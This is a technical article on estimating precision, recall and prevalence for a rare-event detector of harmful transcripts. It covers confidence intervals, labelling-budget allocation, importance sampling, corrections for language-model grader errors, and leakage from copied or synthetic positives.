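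In Mercaldo and colleagues' simulations, adding negatives also narrowed the interval for precision more than adding positives did, though the difference was less dramatic. They simulated 36 combinations of prevalence, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, with 25 to 400 cases in each class and 10,000 samples per setting, and reported results for 12 of the combinations. Raising the number of negatives from 25 to 400 cut the average width of the log-odds interval for precision from 0.29 to 0.09. The same increase in positives cut it only from 0.20 to 0.18.

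The log-odds interval contained the true precision 95.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The usual interval can also include impossible values. For the running detector on a balanced set, it extends from −7% to 23%. But the log-odds interval is undefined when a sample has no false alarms, because the estimated odds are then infinite. That happened in at most about 7.5% of samples in any simulated setting, where false-positive rates were 10% or higher, but it would happen in 37% of the company's balanced sets.

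Mercaldo and colleagues also tried adding a constant to every cell of the confusion table, about 1.92 for a 95% interval. This makes the calculation possible, but the constant can outweigh the data when false alarms are rare. With 90 true positives and no false alarms in a balanced set of 200, it lowers the corrected precision from 100% to 4.6%. The lower figure is closer to the truth, but it comes almost entirely from the constant.

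Similar sampling works well in some medical studies because their tests raise many false alarms. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started from 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one. They kept all 289 and drew between one and four times as many patients without a clot, repeating each draw 100 times. After correction, the median precision of a blood test was 0.30 at every ratio, matching the full group, and the estimates varied less when the sample included more negatives. The test flags 62% of patients without a clot, so even the equal split had about 178 false alarms. The reliability of a precision estimate depends on the number of false alarms in the sample, and a balanced set has enough of them if the detector raises them often.

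Testers who correct the counts for prevalence must also avoid treating the corrected counts as data. Suppose the company draws 100 harmless transcripts, finds one false alarm and multiplies it by 999 to represent all the harmless transcripts. The resulting precision estimate, 90 ÷ (90 + 999), is fine. But if the company applies the ordinary formula for the error of a proportion to 1,089 flags, it gets an interval from 6.6% to 9.9%, which is too narrow because it has seen only 91 flags, one of them a false alarm. Van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) warn against this mistake in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*.

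They compared six ways of calculating the interval, using simulated studies based on real thrombosis patients, and slightly preferred the bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample with replacement many times, recomputes precision each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Mercaldo and colleagues' intervals were sometimes too narrow in these simulations, probably partly because their formula treats prevalence as exact. The bootstrap can't help the company when its sample has no false alarms, because every redrawn sample would also have none and the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

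### Keep the negatives that already have labels

Some researchers discard negatives until the test set has the same prevalence as the population in use. This avoids the need for a correction but loses data. Brabec and colleagues, whose correction for precision the company has been using, argue that testers should keep every negative and correct the score instead. They support this with a theorem about how errors in t and f affect precision.

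Suppose t lies within some margin of its estimate, and f within another margin of its own. Precision depends on the two rates only through f/t, so it is highest when f is at the bottom of its range and t at the top, and lowest in the opposite case. The gap between these two extremes is small when prevalence is close to 0 or 1, because precision is then close to 0 or 1 whatever the exact rates are. It is widest at some prevalence in between. If D is that greatest width, and a and b are the margins for t and f as fractions of their estimates, then

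[(1 − D)/(1 + D)]² = [(1 − a)/(1 + a)] × [(1 − b)/(1 + b)].

If a and b are equal, D equals both of them. If they differ, D is smaller than the larger one. So the range of possible precision is never wider, at any prevalence, than the larger of the two relative margins. (If each rate has a 95% interval, both intervals hold together with a probability of about 90%, which is therefore the guarantee for precision.)

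Brabec and colleagues give the example of a detector with a true positive rate of t = 0.6 ± 0.06 and a false positive rate of f = 0.001 ± 0.0001. Both relative margins are 10%, so the range for precision is at most 10 percentage points wide. Increasing the margin for f by only 0.0004, to 0.0005, raises this bound to 50 points. The range's actual maximum width is then about 31 points, at a prevalence of roughly 0.145%, where precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

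For the detector in the running example, with margins of one standard error, testing on 100 negatives gives a bound of 99 points, which is nearly useless. Testing on all 99,900 negatives gives a bound of about 3 points. At that size, the remaining error comes about equally from t and f, so finding more positives would help as much as adding more negatives.

The exact equation is also useful for planning. Suppose the company has its 100 positives, so a is 3.3%, and wants D to be no more than 10 points, again with margins of one standard error. Under the simple bound, f needs a relative error of 10%, which requires 9,900 negatives. Solving the exact equation shows that 16.6% is enough, which requires only about 3,600 negatives.

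Planners should be careful with bounds that ignore how rare false alarms are. Brabec and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sample size for any required margin, but warn that it is very loose. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.001 to within 0.0005 with 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 7.4 million negatives, while the usual normal approximation requires about 15,000.

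To show the effect of discarding negatives, the researchers tested how well ResNet-50, an image classifier, found pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, in the validation set of the ImageNet collection. Agamas made up 0.1% of the images, and the researchers wanted precision-recall curves for a prevalence of 1%. They computed one curve from the full set with the prevalence correction. For comparison, they randomly discarded negatives until agamas made up 1% of the images, which left 5,000 images, and repeated this 30 times. The curves from the smaller sets scattered widely around the corrected curve.

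Every small set contained the same agamas, so all of the scatter came from the choice of negatives. At a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.001, for example, the full set would contain about 50 false alarms and a small set about five. The small sets were still far from balanced, with 99 negatives for each positive. A class-balanced set would have contained only about 50 negatives, and most such sets would have had no false alarms at that threshold. The experiment doesn't show how far the full-data curve is from the true curve, because all the sets had the same few positives.

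### Effective sample size

Reweighting keeps all the negatives, but a file of 100,000 weighted transcripts doesn't contain as much information as 100,000 equally weighted ones. Its effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted cases that would give the same variance. If each case has a weight w and all cases have the same variance, the weighted average has a variance of that amount multiplied by Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n cases has the same amount divided by n. Setting the two equal gives

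effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw².

If the weights for balanced accuracy are scaled to sum to 100,000, each harmful transcript has a weight of 500 and each harmless one has a weight of about 0.5. The squared weights sum to about 25 million, so the effective sample size is 100,000² ÷ 25 million, or about 400.

With these weights, the formula simplifies to 4n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋). *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), a study that predicts the properties of tumours from microscope images, derives the same expression by applying Hoeffding's inequality to balanced accuracy. The effective sample size equals the actual size when the classes are equal, and falls to 36% of it with a 10:90 split. With only 100 positives, the company cannot raise the effective sample size above 400, however many negatives it adds. A set with 200 of each class also has an effective size of 400, so under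 this formula, adding unlimited negatives to the balanced set of 200 helps no more than doubling both classes.

The formula assumes that positives and negatives have equal variance, but the outputs of the detector in the running example have a variance of 0.09 per case on harmful transcripts and 0.0099 on harmless ones. With these values, the 100,000 transcripts estimate balanced accuracy only as precisely as a balanced set of 222, with 111 of each class. The figure of 400 is useful for a quick check before the rates are known, but it can be too high or too low.

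Weighting can also go in the opposite direction. To estimate ordinary accuracy, the company could weight its balanced set of 200 transcripts to match a prevalence of 0.1%. Each positive would then get a weight of 0.002 and each negative 1.998. The positives would hardly count, so the effective sample size would be about 100. A random sample of 200 transcripts would estimate accuracy better, even though it would probably contain no harmful ones.

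### Splitting a labelling budget

If the labels don't exist yet, the company has to decide how many of each class to pay for. The variances of balanced accuracy and of the log odds of precision both have the form A/n₊ + B/n₋, apart from a constant factor. Moving one label from the negatives to the positives reduces the first term by about A/n₊² and increases the second by about B/n₋². At the best split these changes are equal, since otherwise moving another label would help. Therefore

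n₊/n₋ = √(A/B).

This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who developed it for surveys in 1934. For balanced accuracy, A is t(1 − t) = 0.09 and B is f(1 − f) = 0.0099. The square root of A/B is about 3, so the test set should have about three positives for every negative. For precision, A is (1 − t)/t = 0.111 and B is (1 − f)/f = 99, so the test set should have about 30 negatives for every positive.

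Suppose the company can afford 1,000 labels and can find as many harmful transcripts as it wants for the same price as harmless ones. The table compares the two best splits with an equal one, again assuming that the sample rates match the true ones.

| Positives / negatives | Best for | Standard error of balanced accuracy | Approximate 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 751 / 249 | Balanced accuracy | 0.0063 | 2.6% to 24% |
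| 500 / 500 | | 0.0071 | 3.6% to 18% |
| 32 / 968 | Precision | 0.0266 | 4.5% to 15% |

In *Sample size for positive and negative predictive value in diagnostic research*, Steinberg, Fine and Chappell (2008) likewise found that the best split for precision is often far from equal. Their formulas are for studies that must show that a test's precision exceeds a chosen value. Like the approximation used here, the formulas rely on large samples, and Steinberg (2006), on a companion page to the paper, provides code for checking them by simulation in smaller samples. The company should also check the approximation by simulation before relying on a split with 32 positives, since the detector would miss only about three of them.

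The best split under Neyman allocation depends on t and f, the rates the test is supposed to measure. Testers can use rates from an earlier version of the detector, or label a small pilot sample and divide the rest of the budget according to the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive split to shorten the final confidence interval in a related task, measuring an automated grader's errors on positives and negatives. A pilot with no false alarms would be a poor guide, because an estimate of f = 0 would imply that measuring balanced accuracy requires no more negatives.

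The best split also depends on cost, because positives are usually harder to find. If a positive costs c times as much as a negative, the best ratio of positives to negatives is √(A/B) divided by √c. For the running detector's balanced accuracy, an equal split is best when a positive costs about nine times as much as a negative. At 100 times the cost, the company should buy about three negatives for each positive.

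If the company instead finds positives by labelling random transcripts, it has to label about 1,000 to find each harmful one, and the other 999 or so become labelled negatives without extra work. The company has no reason to discard these negatives, even if they would make the estimate of balanced accuracy only slightly more precise.

An equal split is optimal for balanced accuracy when examples of both classes cost the same and the detector's error rates on them are equal. It is also sensible when the tester knows nothing about the error rates. The variance of a single output is at most 0.25 in either class, so equal numbers minimize the largest possible variance of balanced accuracy. An equal split gives no such guarantee for precision, because the relative error of f grows without limit as false alarms get rarer.

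Janes and Pepe (2006) suggest in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy* that equal splits are so common in medicine partly because they can be optimal for studying whether a marker is associated with a disease. If there is no association, the marker is equally common in patients with and without the disease, so its variance is the same in both classes. Measuring how well the marker classifies patients usually requires a different ratio, which they derive for the ROC curve and the area under it.

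An equal split is a fairly safe compromise for a company that has to report several scores. When positive and negative labels cost the same, an equal split gives a variance of 2(A + B) divided by the budget, and the best split gives (√A + √B)² divided by the budget. The variance from an equal split is therefore never more than twice the minimum. For the detector in the running example, it is 1.25 times the minimum for balanced accuracy and 1.87 times the minimum for the log odds of precision. A split chosen for one score can be much worse for another: with 32 positives and 968 negatives, the best split for the log odds of precision, the variance of balanced accuracy is nearly 18 times its minimum.

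## Finding rare positives to label and correcting for grader errors

The formulas for splitting a labelling budget assume that the company can find harmful transcripts on demand. More often, it has 100,000 unlabelled transcripts and doesn't know which 100 are harmful. It does know which 1,089 the detector flagged, and it usually has a score for every transcript. It can use the flags and scores to choose which transcripts to label, provided it corrects for sampling some transcripts at higher rates than others.

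### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

Suppose graders label a random third of the flagged transcripts (363 of 1,089) and 500 of the 98,911 unflagged ones. They should find about 30 harmful transcripts in the flagged sample. Each had a one-in-three chance of being selected, so it counts as three, which gives an estimate of about 90 for the whole flagged group. An unflagged transcript had only a 500 in 98,911 chance of being selected, so a harmful one found there counts as about 198.

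These multipliers are inverse-probability weights, meaning that a case selected with probability π counts 1/π times. A harmful transcript therefore adds 1/π to the estimated total with probability π, and adds nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1, so the estimated number of harmful transcripts is unbiased. This works for any π above zero, but weighting cannot correct for transcripts that had no chance of selection.

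In stratified sampling, the tester divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. In importance sampling, every case has its own chance of selection, usually higher for cases with higher scores. Both methods weight cases in the same way. The tester uses the score only to choose which cases graders read, not to label them, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

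Estimates of ratios such as recall are still slightly biased in small samples, as they are under random sampling. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021) show in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* that under importance sampling this bias is inversely proportional to the number of labels. The standard error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of labels. Collecting 100 times as many labels cuts the bias to a hundredth and the standard error to a tenth, so the bias hardly matters in a large sample.

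### How much score-based sampling saves

The Reserve Bank of Australia keeps written records of about 22,000 interviews with firms, and a language model scores how likely each paragraph is to be about wages. At a threshold of 0.9, only 7% of paragraphs count as about wages, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 such paragraphs. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) simulated two ways of choosing 600 paragraphs to label from a population of 400,000. The first drew them at random. The second divided the scores into ten bands, drew 60 paragraphs from each, and weighted each band by its share of the population.

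Over 1,000 repetitions, both methods gave an average recall very close to the true value of 0.95, but the standard deviation was 0.034 under random sampling and 0.014 under stratified sampling. Random sampling would need about six times as many labels to match the stratified result. (The paper's table lists these figures as variances, but 0.034 is the standard deviation that 42 positives would give, since √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.034.) The standard deviation of precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036, which is about the drop expected from reading 60 paragraphs above the threshold instead of 42.

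Testers who copy this design should weight the counts before computing the score. Gray and colleagues' formula for F1 instead takes a weighted average of each stratum's F1, which can give a very different result. If the company's two strata are the flagged and unflagged transcripts, F1 is 0.153 for the flagged transcripts and zero for the unflagged ones, because a true positive must be flagged. The weighted average is below 0.002, while the detector's F1 over all transcripts is 0.151.

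Yahoo Mail sorts emails into categories such as travel and invoices, some of which make up less than 1% of all mail. Its staff wanted to recheck each classifier every few weeks, with a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points for both precision and recall. In an illustrative example, 5,000 random emails gave margins of 5.3 and 6.2 points. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) recommends sampling flagged and unflagged emails separately. Adding flagged emails always narrows the interval for precision. The interval for recall is narrowest at one ratio of flagged to unflagged emails and widens slowly beyond it.

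For a classifier with 86% precision and 56% recall, Shang and colleagues calculate that labeling 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails is enough to reach the target margins of error for precision and recall. A random sample would need about 7,700 emails to reach the 5-point margin for recall. The reduction is worthwhile, but 94% of the labels still go to emails that the classifier did not flag.

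A formula from Yilmaz and colleagues shows why so many labels go to unflagged transcripts. Ideally, a case's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of its effect on the score's error. For a recall of R, that size is the square root of the case's probability of being positive, multiplied by 1 − R if the detector flagged it and by R if it didn't. In the running example, a flagged transcript is about 800 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but with R = 0.9 it should have only about three times the chance of selection. Unflagged transcripts are so numerous that about 97% of the labels should go to them. If the company only wants to estimate precision, all the labels should go to flagged transcripts.

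Scores can also help measure prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views go to content that breaks a given rule. Pinterest samples each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of being chosen. Compared with sampling by views alone, this increased the share of positives in the labelled sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the rule.

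Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers before using it to sample. Increasing the power from zero, which ignores the score, to one narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. A power of two narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. At a power of four, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a power of one. At that power, a positive with a low score has a tiny chance of selection and a very large weight, so most samples leave it out and the few that include it give an estimate that is far too high.

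The researchers also made the risk score less accurate, as might happen when content changes. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, as the theory predicts, but the interval became 27% wider and then 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed, so it gave no useful warning. The share of positives in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, which made it a better warning sign.

Marchant and Rubinstein don't fix the chances of selection in advance. Their method, adaptive importance sampling, works in stages:

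1. Use the detector's scores to make a first guess at how likely each case is to be positive.
2. Calculate the chances of selection that would minimise the variance of the chosen score if that guess were right.
3. Draw a small batch of cases, label them, and record the weight of each.
4. Update the guess with the new labels and return to step 2.

To learn from few labels, they group cases with similar scores into 256 bins and assume that neighbouring bins have similar shares of positives. The estimates converge on the true value even if this assumption is wrong, as long as every relevant case keeps some chance of selection and the weights don't become too extreme.

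They tested the method on seven datasets with 1,000 repetitions each. One dataset contained 53,753 pairs of product listings, with about 1,075 non-matching pairs for every match, so its positives were about as rare as the company's harmful transcripts. Random sampling's mean squared error for F1 was at least ten times that of any method that favoured likely positives. The same was true of a stratified method that drew from each stratum in proportion to its size, but sampling this way loses most of the advantage that Gray and colleagues found.

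After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. It improved little on ordinary importance sampling where the classifier's scores were accurate, and random sampling was competitive where positives were more common.

Labels chosen to estimate one score can be poor for estimating another, so Marchant and Rubinstein suggest drawing some cases at random. If a tenth of the draws are random, no case can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a purely random sample.

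### Positives among the unflagged cases

The examples where score-based sampling worked well had either fairly common positives or scores that located most of the rare ones. The company may have neither. Suppose it reads all 1,089 flagged transcripts, finds the 90 harmful ones, and labels a random 500 of the other 98,911. Ten of those 98,911 are harmful, so the sample contains an average of 0.05 harmful transcripts.

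| Harmful transcripts in the sample of 500 | Probability | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 198 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 396 | 19% |

The estimated number of misses is still unbiased, because 198 × 0.05 is about 10. But no single sample can give an estimate near 10, so the estimated recall is never near the true 90%. Estimated recall averages 97% over many samples, so the bias in ratios is no longer negligible.

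The sample will most likely contain no harmful transcripts, which would make recall look perfect. But if 0.6% of the unflagged transcripts were harmful, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that there are at most about 591 misses. That puts recall at or above 90 ÷ (90 + 591), or about 13%.

The usual standard error formulas don't reveal this. When the sample contains no misses, the estimated recall is 100% and its estimated standard error is zero. Yilmaz and colleagues point out a similar problem when a sample contains no true positives, and add a tiny constant to each term to keep the estimated error above zero. Like the constant that Mercaldo and colleagues tried, their constant makes the calculation possible but adds no information.

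Labelling more transcripts helps slowly. To show that recall is above 80%, the company would need to label about 12,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing harmful. Because the unflagged group contains ten harmful transcripts, the chance of that is only about 27%. For a margin of 5 points on the detector's recall, the formula that Shang and colleagues use gives a sample of more than 120,000 unflagged transcripts, which is more than the company has. They needed far fewer emails to test their classifier because over 2% of the emails it rejected were positives, compared with 0.01% of the company's unflagged transcripts.

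Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find documents they must hand over in a court case. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents the software rejected. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

Suppose a legal case has 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. The software finds 9,000 of these and leaves the other 1,000 among the 89,000 documents it rejects. If lawyers read 500 of the rejected documents, they should find about six relevant ones. They could then estimate that elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, is between about 0.4% and 2.6%, so recall is between about 80% and 96%. That range may be narrow enough to be useful.

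The elusion rate is much less informative for the company. It is 0.01% for the running detector and would be only 0.1% for a detector that never flags anything. Even with the latter, a sample of 500 transcripts would contain nothing harmful 61% of the time. A low elusion rate is therefore weak evidence of good recall when positives are rare. To judge recall, the company has to multiply the rate and its upper bound by the number of unflagged transcripts and compare the results with the number of positives it has found.

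Sampling the unflagged transcripts by score can improve the estimate of recall without raising its lower bound much. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 2,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. If the company read all 2,000, it would find those eight and estimate recall at 90 ÷ 98, or 92%. But 96,911 transcripts would remain. If the company sampled 500 of these and found nothing harmful, the group could still contain up to about 579 harmful transcripts, so the lower bound on recall would remain about 13%.

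The 92% figure is credible only if transcripts with very low scores are almost never harmful. That assumption may be reasonable for a familiar kind of harm, but it is much less reasonable for kinds the detector's designers didn't anticipate, since those transcripts could easily have some of the lowest scores.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

The example so far has assumed that every label is correct, but real graders make mistakes. Labelling is also expensive, which is a reason to use a language model as the grader. Dobi and colleagues report that doing so at Pinterest cut costs by more than 90%, with decisions of comparable quality. The company in the example could have a language model label all 100,000 transcripts, which would remove the sampling problem, but it would then have to account for the model's errors.

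Let p be the true share of harmful transcripts and q the share that the grader calls harmful. Let r be the grader's true-positive rate and e its false-positive rate. The grader correctly labels a share rp of all transcripts as harmful, and wrongly labels a share e(1 − p) as harmful, so

q = rp + e(1 − p) = e + (r − e)p.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − e) ÷ (r − e).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models. If the grader has the same rates as the detector in our running example, r = 0.90 and e = 0.01, it labels 1.089% of transcripts harmful, about eleven times the true share. The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true share.

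When positives are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate much more than misses do. Missing 10% of the positives lowers the measured rate by a tenth, while a false-positive rate equal to the prevalence roughly doubles it. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose prompts that minimise the grader's false-positive rate, provided its true-positive rate is high enough.

The company has to estimate r and e from a calibration set of transcripts labelled by both humans and the grader. Suppose this set has 500 negatives. The standard error of e is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500), or 0.45 percentage points. Dividing by r − e gives a standard error of 0.50 points for the corrected rate, five times the rate the company is trying to measure. The table shows how much a single false alarm changes the corrected rate, assuming the company knows r exactly.

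| False alarms among 500 negatives | Probability | Estimate of e | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.6% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 18% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 15% | 1.2% | −0.13% |
| 7 | 10% | 1.4% | −0.35% |

About 38% of calibration sets would have six or more false alarms and give a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether language models recommend items outside a given catalogue, had this problem with a film dataset. Only three labelled items were outside the catalogue, so the grader's error rate on such items was very uncertain. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the paper treats the uncorrected rates as its main results.

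*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a grader can barely tell positives from negatives, because the denominator, r − e, is then close to zero. The company's grader doesn't have that problem, with r − e at 0.89. Its correction is unstable because q and e are almost equal, so the error in q − e is large relative to the difference itself.

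A simpler option is to ignore the grader. The company could have humans label random transcripts and report the share that are harmful. It would need about 4,000 human labels to get a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, which is half the true rate. The correction would need about 50,000 labelled negatives to reach the same precision.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the corrected rate has a lower variance than a rate estimated directly from the same number of human labels, assuming that the grader can label unlimited cases for free. For a grader that is right 99% of the time on both classes, the corrected rate would have the lower variance only if the prevalence is between about 1% and 99%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of positives would need a false-positive rate below about 0.07%. The paper also tested seven language models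 as judges of which chatbot response people would prefer. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels on that task, though the strongest came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Pinterest staff normally publish the uncorrected rate. They apply the correction when the grader's estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. This is sensible if the false-positive rate is very low, but confirming that takes many labels. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the threshold for the false-positive rate is 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the grader is below this threshold would take about 30,000 human-labelled negatives with no false alarms.

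### Choosing a calibration set

Testers often calibrate a grader on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 1,000 human labels, that means 500 of each. The 500 negatives give the corrected rate the standard error of 0.50 points calculated above. The error from the positives is only about 0.0015 points because any error in r is multiplied by the very small p, so labeling 500 positives barely improves the precision of the corrected rate.

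The rule for dividing labels in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would give the company about 29 negatives for each positive. This is too few negatives because the rule uses the measured rate in place of the true one, and here the measured rate is eleven times too high. Minimising the variance exactly gives about 330 negatives per positive. In practice, both ratios mean labelling almost only negatives, but even 1,000 negatives would leave a standard error of 0.35 points.

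A balanced calibration set doesn't bias the Rogan–Gladen correction, though, because r and e are rates within each class. Some other corrections need a calibration set with the same class mix as the population. Basic prediction-powered inference, for example, takes the grader's rate on all transcripts and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in the calibration set. In a random calibration set, this difference averages −0.99 percentage points, which brings the measured 1.09% down to the correct 0.10%.

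In a balanced set, the grader misses 10% of the positives and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives, so the average difference is (10 − 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points in the other direction. Adding this to the measured rate gives 5.6%, or 56 times the true rate. To use this method with a balanced set, the company must first weight the calibration cases to match the population's mix of positives and negatives, which is difficult because it is trying to estimate that mix.

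Like correcting precision for prevalence, the Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the transcripts it labels. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their human-checked cases from the same daily sample that the grader labels, with the same selection probabilities. They also recheck the grader whenever its underlying model changes, because recall differed between models by at least ten percentage points.

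The same condition applies to a company that wants to calibrate a grader once and use it on several AI models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is allowed if the grader's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the response. Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each model, which costs more, but the company doesn't have to assume that the grader is equally accurate on every model's responses.

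Checking that the grader's total is about right isn't enough, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on the human-labelled items, which partly offset each other and left a bias of only 4 percentage points in the overall rate. If positives had been much rarer, there would have been few false negatives to offset the false positives.

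### Checking every flagged case by hand

When positives are rare, the company can avoid most of the problems caused by false positives by having people read every transcript that the grader calls harmful. All 999 false alarms are among those 1,089 transcripts, so reading all of these transcripts removes the false alarms and leaves 90 confirmed cases. If the human readers are right, the company knows the grader's exact precision on these transcripts and no longer needs to estimate e. It also knows that at least 0.09% of all its transcripts are harmful.

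To estimate the total, including the cases that the grader missed, the company divides the 90 confirmed cases by r. If the grader caught 90 of 100 known positives in a calibration set, the estimate is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 harmful transcripts, with a standard error of about 3. This is a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points, down from 0.50. The only error rate that the company needs is r, which it can estimate from the positives in a balanced calibration set, though these positives barely helped with the earlier correction.

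This estimate assumes that the known positives are typical of all harmful transcripts. The company probably found them through user reports or an earlier filter, and such cases may be easier to recognise than the rest. If the grader catches 90% of the known positives but only 45% of harmful transcripts in general, the true total is 200, and the company could not detect the difference from the 1,089 transcripts. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would test the assumption directly, but even if the company labelled 500 and found no positives, the grader could still have missed up to about 591 harmful transcripts.

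Human mistakes in that sample can also have a large effect on the estimate. If a reader wrongly labels one of the 500 unflagged transcripts as harmful, it counts as 198 misses, and the estimated recall falls from 100% to 31%. A reader with a false-positive rate of just 0.2% would make one such mistake per sample on average. The company should therefore get a second opinion on every positive from the unflagged group. Similarly, when the measured rate moves unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send the positives that most influence the estimate to policy experts. Rechecking positives won't catch harmful transcripts that the first reader labeled harmless, so some of the apparent negatives need rereading too.

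Readers should also label transcripts without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. The company's readers could then confirm too many of the flagged transcripts and miss harmful ones among the unflagged. Mixing the two groups before labelling would help, although readers may still get used to answering "harmless" because so few of the unflagged transcripts are harmful.

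## Repeated and synthetic positives

A company that can't find more harmful transcripts may try to make more from the ones it has, most simply by copying them. Suppose its test set includes each of its 100 harmful transcripts ten times. The detector flags every copy of the 90 it catches and no copy of the 10 it misses, so the estimated true-positive rate, t, is 900 ÷ 1,000, still 0.90. But the usual standard error, √(t(1 − t)/n₊), falls from 0.030 to 0.0095 because n₊ is now 1,000 instead of 100.

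The copies contain no new information, so the true standard error is still 0.030. If the company repeatedly collected 100 new harmful transcripts and included each one ten times, the estimate would vary from set to set as much as it would without the copies. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of √10 (about 3.2). It gives a 95% interval of 88% to 92% instead of 84% to 96%, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate a little less than half the time. With 999 copies of each transcript, enough to match the number of harmless ones, the naive standard error would be too small by a factor of about 32.

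A bootstrap that redraws single rows makes the same mistake, because it treats the copies as separate cases. The company can fix this by resampling whole original cases. It gives each original transcript a number, draws 100 of these numbers with replacement, includes all ten copies of a transcript each time its number comes up, and recomputes the score. The standard error is then 0.030 again. (The same method works for several prompts or runs based on one case, although their results usually aren't identical.)

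### Copies in both the training and the test data

Copying does more damage when the company uses the same transcripts to train a detector and to test it:

1. The company copies each of its 100 harmful transcripts ten times, which gives 1,000 harmful rows.
2. It shuffles them together with the harmless transcripts and sets aside a random fifth of all rows for testing.
3. Each harmful row in the test set has nine copies elsewhere. The chance that none of them is in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.
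4. The company trains a detector on the other four fifths. A detector that merely memorises its training rows will recognise practically every harmful row in the test.

The measured true-positive rate will be close to 100%, even if the detector can't recognise any new harmful transcripts. This is called leakage, because the training data contains information about the test cases. Making more copies doesn't reduce the error. To prevent it, the company has to split the original transcripts into training and test sets first, then copy only those in the training set.

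Synthetic positives leak in the same way if they closely resemble the real cases they came from. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. A classifier had a ROC area of 0.49 without oversampling and 0.48 when they used SMOTE on the training data only. When they used SMOTE before splitting the data, the ROC area was 0.95.

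Vandewiele and colleagues investigated studies that claimed to predict preterm birth almost perfectly from electrical recordings of the uterus. The studies used a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of this dataset and suspected that eleven had oversampled before splitting the data. They rebuilt the methods of all eleven and ran each with oversampling before the split and again with oversampling after it. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve for six.

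| Classifier | Published | Oversampling before the split | Oversampling after the split | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine (another study) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

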